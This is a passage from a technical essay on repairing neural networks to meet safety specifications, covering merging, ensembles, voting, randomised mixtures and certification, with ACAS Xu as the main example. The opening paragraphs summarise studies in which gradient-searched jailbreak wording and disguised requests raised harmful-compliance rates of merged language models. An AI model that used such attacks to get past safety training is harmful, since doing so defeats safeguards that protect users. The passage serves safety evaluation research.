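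Ma and colleagues then ran an attack that uses gradients to search for wording that defeats a particular model, much as a falsifier searches for counterexamples. The compliance rates of the Qwen mathematics merges rose from 0.10–0.24 to 0.28–0.38, while those of the Llama merges stayed at or below 0.12. The unmerged Qwen model's rate also rose, from 0.24 to 0.48, so merging had not created the weakness, which the fixed prompts had failed to reveal in both the merged and unmerged Qwen models.

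Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested something closer to a repair game, in which different networks satisfy different rules. They fine-tuned one copy of a small language model to grade how harmful a medical request is, and another to refuse requests disguised to get past its safety training. An equal average of the weights refused 81.1% of the disguised requests, compared with 88.0% for the refusal model. It graded harm correctly only 12.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the grading model and 25% for guessing among the four grades.

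The two sets of weight changes were almost perpendicular, so they did not cancel. But the refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues suspected the amount of training data, since the refusal model had seen about 29 times as many examples. With equal amounts of data, the averaged model still graded only 10.5% of requests correctly and refused 58.8%, compared with 77.0% for the new refusal model. It was now much worse at each task than the model trained for that task.

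*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents merging as an efficient way to improve alignment. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) found that results depend on the mixing ratio, the pair of models and the task, and recommends safety checks before deployment. The two experiments measured safety as rates on test prompts and under attack. Neither started from verified networks or proved a property of the merged model, so they can show that averaging destroys a behaviour but not that it preserves one on every input.

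### Averaging the scores

An ensemble that averages scores runs all T networks on the input and takes the mean of each score. If the set of allowed outputs is convex and contains every network's output, it also contains their average. This is true whatever the networks' weights are, so the order and scale of the hidden units do not matter.

An ensemble that averages the networks' scores can be safe even if some of the networks are not. If the violation is a convex function of the scores, Jensen's inequality implies that the ensemble's violation at an input is at most the average of the networks' violations there. The ensemble's worst-case violation is therefore at most the mixture's worst-case expected violation. Chen and colleagues used this argument to obtain their guarantee for averaged predictions.

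When an ensemble averages the networks' scores and the violation is linear in the scores, unclipped violations are the right measure. In the earlier example, networks A and B had violations of −1 and 0.2 at one input and 0.2 and −1 at another. Their average of −0.4 was misleading for a mixture, but it is the ensemble's actual violation at both inputs. A's wide margin at the first input makes up for B's failure there, and the reverse holds at the second, so averaging two unsafe networks gives a safe predictor.

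For other rules, averaging safe outputs can produce an unsafe one. Suppose there are three advisories, the lowest score wins, and the first advisory is forbidden. Two networks with scores (1, 0, 5) and (1, 5, 0) are both safe, because each gives some other advisory a lower score than the first. But they favor different advisories, so their average is (1, 2.5, 2.5) and the ensemble gives the forbidden advice. Each network had a margin of 1, and the ensemble has a violation of 1.5.

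*Reluplex* lists ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks, and exactly half of them have convex output sets.

| Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Does averaging scores preserve it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Yes |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" not the highest score | 36 | No |
| Intruder ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" not the lowest score | 42 | No |
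| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly | "Clear of conflict" not the lowest score | 42 | No |
| Intruder near, coming from the left | "Strong right" lowest | 1 | Yes |
| Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" lowest | 1 | Yes |
| Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn lowest | 1 | No |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" lowest | 1 | No |
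| Intruder nearby after "weak right" | "Strong left" lowest | 1 | Yes |
| Intruder far away after "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" lowest | 1 | Yes |

As with the last layer, a rule that specifies the one correct advisory is convex, and a rule that only excludes an advisory or allows either of two is not. Convex rules account for 49 of the 171 combinations of rule and network in the table, and 45 of those involve the rule that limits a single score. The rule that Boetius and colleagues repaired in 34 networks is not convex.

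Users can make the excluding rules convex, as for the last layer, by specifying the required turn in advance for each part of the input region. Every network in the run must then train against the same stricter rule. If each network could choose its own turn, the reweighting game could easily produce the disagreement in the example, because it trains each network on different weights.

### Majority votes on two-way decisions

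Suppose each network chooses between two answers, one of which is right at each input. If at each input fewer than half of the networks are wrong, the majority vote is right at every input, even if every network is wrong somewhere. For example, if three networks each fail at only one input, each at a different input, their majority vote is safe even though no single network is.

The reweighting game can produce such a set of networks. Suppose that for any weights on a list of m inputs, the training oracle can return a network whose errors carry a total weight of at most 1/2 − γ. Multiplicative weights then shift towards the inputs that many networks get wrong. By the regret bound, after T rounds the share of networks that are wrong at any one input is at most

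1/2 − γ + √(2 ln m / T),

which is below 1/2 once T exceeds 2(ln m)/γ². This is the boosting argument of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who used it to combine many classifiers that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one.

The oracle doesn't need to come close to the best possible network. With 1,000 inputs, 1,382 networks are enough if the oracle is always right on 60% of the weight, and 87 if it is always right on 90%. The argument fails if the oracle can only reach 50%. In the earlier example of two networks that break different rules, equal weights leave every available network wrong on half of the weight, and an even vote ends in a tie.

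The guarantee covers the listed inputs, and it extends to a box through the same grid as before, with a spacing of 0.01, if a network counts as right at a grid point only when its margin there is at least 0.005·L. An oracle that is right on 90% of the weight by this stricter count needs only 288 rounds for the ten billion grid points of the five-dimensional box, but the adversary still has to evaluate each new network at every point.

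Voting is also used in the theory of learning classifiers that resist small changes to their inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) presents Montasser's joint work with Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro, which shows that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For some of these classes, no method that outputs a member of the class works, but a method that takes a majority vote over members does.

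This result is a strong reason not to insist on a single network from the original class, but it is about statistical learning, where the learner sees a sample of inputs, has to do well on new ones from the same source, and may fail on a small fraction of them. A safety specification must hold for every input in the region it covers, and the repair learner already knows that whole region.

### Votes among five advisories

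With more than two options, the usual rule is plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. A minority can therefore decide the outcome. If 24 of 100 networks advise "clear of conflict" and 19 advise each of the four turns, "clear of conflict" wins even though the other 76 networks gave safe advice.

With k options, one of them forbidden, plurality voting is certain to avoid the forbidden option only if that option gets less than 1/k of the votes. Below that share, the other k − 1 options average more than 1/k each, so at least one of them has more votes. At or above 1/k, the remaining votes may split evenly, and the forbidden option can tie or win. For five advisories, the limit is one fifth.

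This makes the training oracle's task much harder. With 1,000 inputs and an oracle that is right on 90% of the weight, it takes 1,382 rounds to bring every input's share of wrong networks below one fifth, compared with 87 rounds to bring it below one half. An oracle that is right on only 75% of the weight gives no guarantee for plurality voting, although it would still suffice for a two-way vote.

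Voting first on whether to advise "clear of conflict" recovers the higher limit. The ensemble gives that advice only if more than half of the networks do, and otherwise takes the most popular turn. This gives more protection to the rules that forbid "clear of conflict" but less to some others. The table shows the share of wrong votes below which each procedure is certain to be safe.

| Rule | Plurality among all five | "Clear of conflict" or a turn first |
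| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear of conflict" forbidden | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Both strong turns forbidden | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" allowed | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| One named advisory required | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The limit for strong turns falls because votes for "clear of conflict" are discarded when they make up just under half of the total. If 49% of the networks advise "clear of conflict", 16% each weak turn and 19% "strong left", the majority vote on the first question selects a turn, and "strong left" then wins. Plurality voting would have given "clear of conflict", which is allowed.

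Neither procedure can enforce the two rules for a distant, slow intruder. One rule limits the value of a score and the other concerns which advisory has the highest score, but a vote on the best advisory doesn't determine either of these.

### The cost of keeping T networks

An ensemble of T networks takes T times as much memory and computation as the original network. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, so the 45 networks together take about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Replacing each one with an ensemble of 87 would take about 208 megabytes. Replacing each with 1,382 would take 3.3 gigabytes, more than the 2-gigabyte lookup table that the original 45 networks were meant to replace.

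The ensemble also needs its own proof of safety, because the game's guarantees cover only a list of inputs, rest on an unproven training oracle and, for averaged scores, allow a small violation. A verifier that treats the ensemble as one large network has to handle 300·T ReLU units. The completeness proof in *Reluplex* uses a strategy that solves a linear program for every combination of active and inactive units, up to 2^300 programs for one network and 2^(300·T) for the ensemble. Practical verifiers avoid most of these cases, but the worst case is exponential in T.

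Averaging can make verification hard even when each network is trivial to verify. *Reluplex* proves hardness by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses of three terms each. For inputs of 0 and 1, a gadget with one ReLU unit outputs 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise, and a final unit adds up the gadgets' outputs.

The same idea works for an ensemble:

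1. Make each clause gadget a separate network.
2. For each variable x between 0 and 1, add a network that computes |2x − 1|, which reaches 1 only at x = 0 and x = 1.
3. Average the outputs of all N networks.

Every network has at most two ReLU units and never outputs more than 1. The average reaches 1 if the puzzle has a solution, and otherwise it never exceeds 1 − 1/N. Deciding whether the ensemble stays below a limit between these two values is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. (*Reluplex* uses a different gadget to force inputs close to 0 or 1, but the printed version also accepts x = 1/2. The hardness theorem is still true.)

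For a convex rule, the user can avoid verifying the ensemble as a whole by averaging the T networks' certified upper bounds on their violation. This average is a valid upper bound for the ensemble and takes only T ordinary verifier runs. It may be too pessimistic, because the networks may have their worst violations at different inputs. Splitting the region into smaller cells and averaging the bounds separately in each cell makes it tighter.

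Votes allow a similar shortcut. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of an odd number of models keep the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of an input, their majority vote does too. For repair, one can split the region into cells and verify every network on each cell. For a two-way decision, the majority vote is safe if each cell has more than half of the networks passing, even if no network passes on every cell. If too few pass on a cell, the user can split it further, but this may never succeed if the networks' errors are too widespread.

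*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies an ensemble by sampling, extending randomised smoothing from single image classifiers to ensembles. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the ensemble on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If a statistical lower bound on that answer's probability exceeds one half, no perturbation of the image within a certain distance can change the answer. Otherwise the method abstains. It does not analyse individual ReLU units, and its computation grows only in proportion to the number of networks.

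Sadig and colleagues report that, on three image datasets, their method had higher certified accuracy on average than the methods they compared it with. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same within a given distance of the image. Unlike a repair guarantee, this certificate holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty, and it covers a ball around one input. It also applies to the smoothed predictor, which has to run all the networks on many noisy copies of the input for every answer. To guarantee the head-on rule this way, a user would have to cover the whole five-dimensional box with such balls.

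### Distilling the ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger predictor. This removes the extra computation at run time, and the student can have the original architecture. But training compares the student with the larger predictor at only finitely many inputs, so the student may violate the specification at other inputs, like any other trained network.

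If the student's scores are within δ of the ensemble's at every input, the difference between any two scores changes by at most 2δ. So for a rule that compares scores, a student of an ensemble with margin 2δ is safe. But proving that the scores are this close everywhere requires verifying the student and all T networks together. Verifying the student directly against the specification involves only one network and doesn't require the ensemble to be safe.

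Two networks can have similar scores on average but often give different advice. Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired ACAS Xu network with its original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs. One repaired network's scores differed from the original's by only 0.16 on average, similar to the differences for other repaired networks, but its advice matched the original's on only 14.5% of the grid. Nearly all the other networks in the same experiments matched on more than 97%. If the 14.5% figure is not a misprint, the original must have had nearly tied scores over much of the grid, so tiny changes altered which score was lowest.

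A safe student may also not exist. In the example of three networks that each fail at a different input, the vote is safe, but a student chosen from those three cannot be safe. Even when a good single solution exists, Chen and colleagues' hardness result rules out a general efficient method for extracting it from a good mixture. A larger student can represent the ensemble exactly, but it loses the saving in size.

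Sadig and colleagues use distillation earlier. They train a teacher, train several noisy students on its outputs, and then certify the ensemble of students, so they never have to transfer a guarantee from one predictor to another. They also note that attackers have defeated distillation used as a defence on its own. For repair, a student distilled from the ensemble is best treated as a new candidate for the verifier. If it passes, the user has a safe network of the original size and can discard the ensemble. If it fails, the user can start an ordinary repair loop from the student with the new counterexample.

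## Deploying a random mixture of networks

A user can also keep the T networks separate and draw one at random to answer each query. This takes the memory of T networks but the computation of only one. The guarantee from the reweighting game applies directly to this mixture, even if the violation is not convex. How useful the guarantee is depends on whether one averages over the networks before or after searching for the worst input.

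### Two guarantees that sound alike

The worst-case expected violation of a mixture is the largest value, over all inputs x in X, of the networks' average clipped violation at x. The expected worst-case violation is the average of each network's largest clipped violation, which may occur at a different input for each network. The expected worst-case violation is at least as large as the worst-case expected violation, because a network's violation at a shared input cannot exceed its own maximum.

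Chen and colleagues' reweighting game bounds the worst-case expected violation, which is the mixture's average violation on the input where that average is largest. A game against an optimal verifier instead bounds the expected worst-case violation, which is the average of each network's largest violation, because the verifier searches for the worst input of each network separately. If this second quantity is at most ε, the network with the smallest worst-case violation is ε-feasible, so the user can deploy it alone and has no reason to randomise.

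The worst-case expected violation can be small even when every network is unsafe, as in the earlier example with a million networks. For a smaller example, suppose 100 networks each fail at a single, different input with a clipped violation of 1. An equal-weight mixture of them has an expected violation of 0.01 at each of the 100 bad inputs and zero elsewhere, but its expected worst-case violation is 1 because every network fails at some input.

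What happens in use depends on when the user draws the network.

| Draw | 100 queries at the same bad input | One query at each of the 100 bad inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once, then kept | 1% chance that all 100 answers are wrong | Exactly one wrong answer, for certain |
| Afresh for every query | 63% chance of at least one wrong answer | 63% chance of at least one wrong answer |

The expected number of wrong answers is 1 in all four cases. A network drawn once has a counterexample, and an opponent who can probe the network will eventually find it. With a fresh draw for each query, each bad query gets a wrong answer with probability 1%, and the chance of answering 100 of them correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This assumes that nobody can predict the draw when choosing the input.

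If all the networks are unsafe, the only way to lower the 1% failure probability is to use more of them. In any mixture of k unsafe networks, at least one has a weight of at least 1/k, so the mixture fails at that network's counterexample with at least that probability. Getting the failure probability down to at most one in a billion at every input would therefore take at least a billion networks.

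### Cancellation and clipping

The example used clipped violations. With signed violations, negative values could offset positive ones, as in the earlier mixture of networks A and B, which had a negative expected violation even though it gave a forbidden output half the time.

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) proves a guarantee of this signed kind. Its game resembles Chen and colleagues' reweighting game but also includes the performance loss. The resulting mixture nearly satisfies each constraint on average, and its expected performance is close to that of the best single network that satisfies all of them.

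Signed averages suit the problems they had in mind. One of their examples is a fairness rule under which at least 80% of a classifier's positive predictions must go to a minority group. The rule concerns a proportion over many people, so if the user draws a new network for each person, networks above 80% make up for networks below it. The head-on rule for ACAS Xu, however, applies to every encounter, and a wide margin in one encounter doesn't make up for a collision in another.

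Constrained reinforcement learning has the same problem. A policy must earn a high reward while keeping its expected total cost per episode, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. If the learner exceeds the limit by 5 in every odd episode and stays 5 below it in every even one, its signed violations add up to zero, although it broke the limit in half of the episodes. Researchers in that field call this error cancellation, and some of them avoid it by using a stricter form of regret that counts negative violations as zero. Even a policy with zero regret of this kind only satisfies a limit on expected cost, so its cost in an individual episode can still exceed the limit.

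With clipped violations, a bound on the average violation implies a bound on the probability of a serious failure. By Markov's inequality, if the average at an input is at most ε, the networks that violate the specification there by s or more have a total weight of at most ε/s, since they contribute at least s times their weight to the average. With ε = 0.01, the probability of a violation of 0.1 or more is at most 10%.

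The inequality does not limit the probability of a very small violation, and for a rule about advisories even a tiny violation means forbidden advice. Training against a stricter loss, max(0, g(θ, x) + s), can fix this, because that loss exceeds s whenever the network breaks the original specification. If the average of this loss is at most ε, the failure probability is below ε/s. But the networks must then keep a margin of s at nearly all inputs, which may reduce performance or be impossible.

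A bound for each input gives only a weak guarantee for a network that the user draws once and keeps. The probability that the drawn network violates the specification by s or more on at least one of m inputs is at most mε/s. With 1,000 inputs and the numbers above, this bound is 100, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

The loss could also count failures directly, as 1 for a forbidden output and 0 otherwise, so that its average is exactly the failure probability. Gradient training cannot use this loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cotter and colleagues therefore give the two players different functions. The network trains on a smooth upper bound, such as the stricter loss divided by s, while the player who sets the weights uses the real counts. Because the game is no longer zero-sum, the second player needs low swap regret, meaning that it could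 not have gained much by consistently replacing any one of its choices with another. The mixture then nearly satisfies the limits on the real counts, but this guarantee holds only for a finite list of constraints.

### The case for randomised classifiers

The best-known arguments for mixtures come from work on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The adversarial risk of a mixture is the probability that a classifier drawn from it mislabels an attacked image, averaged over images. The attacker knows the mixture and chooses the worst change for each image, but does not see which classifier is drawn.

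Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove that a mixture of two classifiers can beat any deterministic classifier. They take a classifier h_1, find the best attack on it, and train a second classifier h_2 to respond optimally to the attacked images. The mixture has a strictly lower risk than h_1 if h_1 keeps a large enough weight. For a task with two classes, the theorem assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise and incurs a small penalty for changing images, either for each image or in proportion to the size of the change. Without the penalty, the attacker would lose nothing by changing every image, and the proof fails.

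Pinot and colleagues tested a random mixture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a classifier on attacked images. Adding a second classifier, with a weight of 0.2, to an adversarially trained one raised accuracy under attack from 0.42 to 0.55 and lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 0.83 to 0.80. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.40. They claimed no certified accuracy, and remarked that people always find better attacks.

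*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) drops the penalty and lets the attacker randomise too. It proves that the best mixture's risk equals the highest risk an attacker can force by committing to a random attack before the classifier responds, so it makes no difference who moves first once the classifier can randomise. It also shows that randomising gives the attacker no extra power against a fixed mixture.

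Their motivating example has images on a line. Half are at 0 with label −1, and a quarter each are at −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker can move any image by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each has an adversarial risk of 1. An even mixture of the two has a risk of 3/4, because an attacker who moves an image from 0 to one side fools only one of the classifiers.

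A classifier that always answers −1, however, has a risk of only 1/2, so the mixture in this example beats its own two members but does worse than a deterministic classifier outside the pair. In their experiments with one to four networks on CIFAR-10, mixtures gained a little more than one percentage point over adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

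### A stronger attack

The gain that Pinot and colleagues measured disappeared under a better attack. The attack used in their tests follows the gradient of the mixture's expected loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that for linear classifiers this amounts to attacking one auxiliary classifier whose weights are a combination of the members' weights. The auxiliary classifier may not belong to the mixture, so the attack can end at an image that fools neither member, even though attacking either one directly would have fooled it. If the members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel and leave the image unchanged.

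Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time. For each, it finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, adjusts the current change to the image so that it crosses that boundary, and keeps the adjustment if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. If the classifiers are linear and all label the original image correctly, ARC provably finds a harmful change whenever one exists.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The mixtures follow the method of Pinot and colleagues.

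| Network | Single network, adversarial training | Mixture, gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

The mixture was worse than the single network in all five cases, and also on three other image collections. Giving the adversarially trained network all of the weight was best. Restarting the gradient attack from random points did not make the attack stronger, and the estimated accuracy of the mixture rose slightly, to 63.0%. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a mixture of three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Its accuracy was 43.4% under the gradient attack and 14.9% under ARC.

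In repair terms, both attacks are falsifiers, and a weak falsifier can make a mixture look much safer than it is. Proving that a mixture is safe again requires a verifier that analyses all its networks at once.

### When randomness helps

Mixtures can still lower adversarial risk. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an exact condition for two classifiers with adversarial risks η_1 and η_2. Let P be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change. Some mixture has a lower risk than both classifiers if and only if P > |η_1 − η_2|. In that case equal weights are best, and the risk is (η_1 + η_2 − P)/2.

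For example, if the risks are 0.50 and 0.55 and P is 0.15, the even mixture has a risk of 0.45. If P is 0.04, the user should use only the better classifier. The condition also explains why the earlier recipe failed. Its second network had no robustness, so its risk was 1. Mixing it with a network whose risk is 0.54, like the ResNet-20 above, would help only if P exceeded 0.46, but attacks that fool one network usually fool others too.

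They also bound the risk of larger mixtures. A mixture is never worse than its worst member, but an ensemble that averages scores can be worse than all of its members. If the members' risks in increasing order are η_1, η_2, …, η_M, no mixture of them has a risk below the smallest of the ratios η_k/k. When every member can be fooled on every image, all the risks are 1 and this lower bound is 1/M, the same as the earlier limit for unsafe networks.

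Using these results, they developed a training method that adds one network at a time and trains it on attacks against the current mixture. Five ResNet-20 networks reached 47.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the researchers' own attack, compared with 41.99% for one network. Five networks trained independently from different random starts reached 45.77%, so most of the gain came from having several robust networks. A mixture of four did about as well as a deterministic ensemble of four from a competing method (46.44% and 46.34%), with a quarter of the computation per answer.

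*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomness is unnecessary in principle for two-class tasks, because for every randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well under attack. To see why, let h(x) be the probability that the mixture answers "yes" at x, and consider the deterministic rule that answers "yes" whenever h(x) is above a cut-off c.

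1. Take an image whose correct label is "yes", and let q be the lowest value of h that the attacker can reach from it. The mixture fails on this image with probability 1 − q.
2. The rule fails on it if c is at least q. If c is uniform between 0 and 1, this has probability 1 − q as well.
3. Images whose label is "no" work in the same way, so the average risk of the rules over all cut-offs equals the mixture's risk.
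4. At least one cut-off does no worse than the average.

In the example on the line, cut-offs below 1/2 give a risk of 1, and higher ones always give the answer −1, which has a risk of 1/2. The average risk is 3/4, the same as the mixture's. But the deterministic rule has to compute h, so it may need to run every network in the mixture.

The argument fails with three or more classes, where *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025) finds that randomisation can significantly reduce the lowest achievable risk. Suppose there are three images with three different labels, and the attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier can give each shared picture only one label, so it gets at most one of the three images right under attack, and its risk is at least 2/3. A mixture that gives each shared picture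 either of its two possible labels with equal probability has a risk of 1/2. This cannot happen with two classes, because two of any three images have the same label.

Two deterministic classifiers are enough for this mixture. One resolves the three conflicts by favoring the first image over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The other resolves each conflict the opposite way. Under attack, each classifier alone misclassifies all three images.

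This advantage doesn't carry over to a safety specification. The conflict exists because the attacker can make two images with different correct labels look identical. A specification defines the allowed outputs for the input the network actually receives, so if every input has at least one allowed output, some deterministic function satisfies the specification. In repair, a mixture can only make up for the limits of an architecture or the training oracle, and a larger network or better training could remove those limits too.

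### Shrinking the mixture

A game that runs for thousands of rounds produces thousands of networks. Cotter and colleagues show how to reduce them to m + 1 when there are m constraints. The user records the performance loss and the m violations of each of the T networks, then solves a linear program for the weights that minimise the average loss while keeping the average violation of each constraint at or below ε. The original equal weights satisfy these limits, so the new mixture's average loss is no higher than the original's.

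The solution needs at most m + 1 of the T networks, because a linear program has an optimum at a corner of the feasible set, where at least T of the conditions on the T weights hold with equality. One of these conditions is that the weights add up to 1, and at most m are limits on the violations. The remaining conditions, at least T − m − 1 of them, each set a weight to zero.

Cotter and colleagues tried this on the corrupted digits that Chen and colleagues had used, with 100 snapshots from one training run. The program kept a single network, whose test error on the four versions of the digits was between 1.62% and 1.67%, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the mixture of all 100. In a second test, 100 linear models predicted people's incomes under four fairness constraints, and the program kept three. These three reached the required 95% for every group on the training data but only 94.4% for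 women and 94.9% for Black people on the test data, so a mixture that meets the constraints on a list of examples can still break them on other examples.

This limits its use in repair, where every input is a constraint. For a grid of ten billion points, the result allows up to ten billion and one networks, far more than any game produces. The number of networks depends only on the constraints that are tight at the optimum, which may be few but are not guaranteed to be. The user would also have to evaluate every network at every grid point to set up the program. If all of the remaining k networks are unsafe, the mixture fails at some input with probability at least 1/k, so shrinking the mixture raises this lower bound.

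Shrinking the mixture is more useful when each g_i is the worst clipped violation of a whole rule over a region, but the user can then pick a single network instead. If there are ten rules and the average violation of each over the mixture is at most ε, the average of the summed violations is at most 10ε. At least one network's sum is therefore at most 10ε, so that network violates no rule by more than 10ε.

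### Removing the randomness

The user can also fix the random draws in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) notes that critical decisions call for a deterministic output, and analyses a method that draws t random choices once, stores them, and takes a majority vote over the t resulting answers. The number of draws needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of changes available to the attacker.

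For a two-way decision, a majority vote needs only a moderate number of networks. Suppose a mixture is wrong with probability at most 0.1 at each of ten billion grid points. At any one point, the probability that at least half of t independently drawn networks are wrong is at most exp(−0.32t), by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean. With 94 networks, the vote is therefore right at all ten billion points with probability above 99.9%. But each answer then takes 94 network runs, which eliminates the mixture's saving in computation.

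Another method keeps the saving by picking the network with a hash of the input, a scrambled number that is always the same for the same input. The predictor is then deterministic and runs one network per answer. In the example with 100 bad inputs, each has a 1% chance of getting the network that fails on it, so the predictor again has a 63% chance of having a counterexample. If each network instead fails throughout a small region, the region contains many possible inputs, and about 1% of them get the network that fails there. A counterexample is then almost certain to exist, and anyone who knows the hash can compute where it is.

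Choosing the network with the verifier is more reliable than choosing it with a hash. Wherever a mixture's failure probability is below 1, at least one of its networks is safe. The user can split X into cells, run the verifier on each network in each cell, and assign to every cell a network that passes there. If every cell has such a network, the resulting predictor is deterministic, satisfies the whole specification, and runs one network per answer. In the example, network 2 can handle the cell around network 1's bad input. The advice may change abruptly at the borders between cells, and the number of cells may be very large. ACAS Xu already switches between its 45 networks in a similar way, according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

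### What certification demands

Safety rules for critical systems require failure probabilities far below 1%. Under American and European guidance, catastrophic failures of large passenger aircraft should be extremely improbable, meaning about one in a billion per flight hour. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety levels. For functions that operate continuously, the strictest level allows between 10^−9 and 10^−8 dangerous failures per hour, and the most lenient allows between 10^−6 and 10^−5.

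The standards are stated in failures per hour, whereas a mixture's guarantee is per query at the worst input. Converting between them requires knowing how often bad inputs occur. If an aircraft meets one every 10,000 flight hours and the mixture fails there with probability 1%, it gives forbidden advice once in a million hours. If that advice always led to a catastrophe, the rate would be 1,000 times what the standards allow. Arguing that bad inputs are rarer requires an estimate of the traffic, which a specification covering every input is meant to make unnecessary. The estimate also has to account for repeated queries, because an aircraft that stays in a bad region for several seconds draws from the mixture several times.

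These probabilities were also written for hardware that breaks at random. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, calls for more evidence when an error would have worse consequences, but it does not translate that evidence into a failure rate. IEC 61508 treats software errors as systematic faults, which recur whenever the same conditions do and which developers should find and remove. If the verifier has returned a counterexample for every network in a mixture, the developers know of a fault in each one. Choosing a network at random makes each fault appear less often, but a certifier could reasonably ask why the developers had not removed it.

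Random behaviour also makes testing harder. If an input causes a failure 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing no failure, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After an accident, investigators have to work out which network gave the advice. Developers can make this possible by logging every draw, or by using a pseudo-random generator with a recorded starting value, as long as no attacker can obtain that value in advance.

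For the head-on rule, a mixture of unsafe networks is therefore not an acceptable repair. One wrong answer can be fatal, and a mixture of N unsafe networks fails at its worst input with probability at least 1/N. The verifier can instead help the user find a safe network or a safe assignment of networks to cells.

A mixture is easier to justify when the requirement limits the error rate over many separate decisions and each error is easy to correct, as in a spam filter or a screening step before human review. It may also help against an attacker who gets only a few attempts, if failed attempts raise an alarm. In both cases, the user should draw a new network for each query, use clipped violations, and report the failure probability at the worst input.

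## How many oracle calls are needed

A repair method's computing time goes to verifier calls, training calls and evaluations. A training call may take thousands of gradient steps. An evaluation runs the network once on one input, which takes about 13,000 multiplications for an ACAS Xu network. A method that needs few rounds can still be impractical if each round includes ten billion evaluations.

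### Upper bounds

The table gives the worst-case number of rounds each method needs before its guarantee holds to within ε. D is the distance from the starting network to the solution, and G bounds the length of the gradients. The multiplicative-weights rows assume that violations lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | Assumptions | Rounds | Work per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-descent learner | Violation convex in the parameters; verifier returns the worst input | (DG/ε)² | 1 optimal verifier call, 1 gradient step |
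| Gradient-descent learner, strongly convex losses | As above, and every loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction | Smallest T with T/(1 + ln T) ≥ G²/(2με) | 1 optimal verifier call, 1 gradient step |
| Gradient-descent learner, margin γ | Violation convex in the parameters; some solution satisfies the specification with margin γ | Fewer than (GD/γ)², then one final verifier call | 1 call to any verifier, 1 gradient step |
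| Multiplicative weights over m specifications | Training oracle nearly minimises any weighting; user accepts a mixture | (2 ln m)/ε² | 1 training call, m optimal verifier calls |
| Multiplicative weights over a grid with r points along each of d input dimensions | As above, and the violation changes little between grid points | (2d ln r)/ε² | 1 training call, r^d evaluations |

For four specifications and ε = 0.1, multiplicative weights needs about 277 rounds. Tightening ε to 0.01 raises this to about 27,700. With a million specifications and ε = 0.1, it needs only about 2,760. At one minute per training call, 277 rounds take under five hours and 27,700 take 19 days. Chen and colleagues ran 50 rounds with four losses in their digit experiment, which guarantees an ε of only 0.235, as a fraction of the largest possible loss. A sharper analysis of the same update halves that ε and divides the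 round counts by four.

Scaling the violations to between 0 and 1 can make a tolerance much stricter than it looks. If a score can violate its specification by up to 10 units and the user tolerates a violation of 0.1, the scaled tolerance is 0.01, so the game with four specifications needs 27,700 rounds.

With the ten ACAS Xu rules and ε = 0.1, multiplicative weights makes about 460 training calls and 4,600 verifier calls. Each verifier call must be optimal, because the weight update uses the size of the rule's worst violation. The robust training inside each training call requires additional searches for bad inputs.

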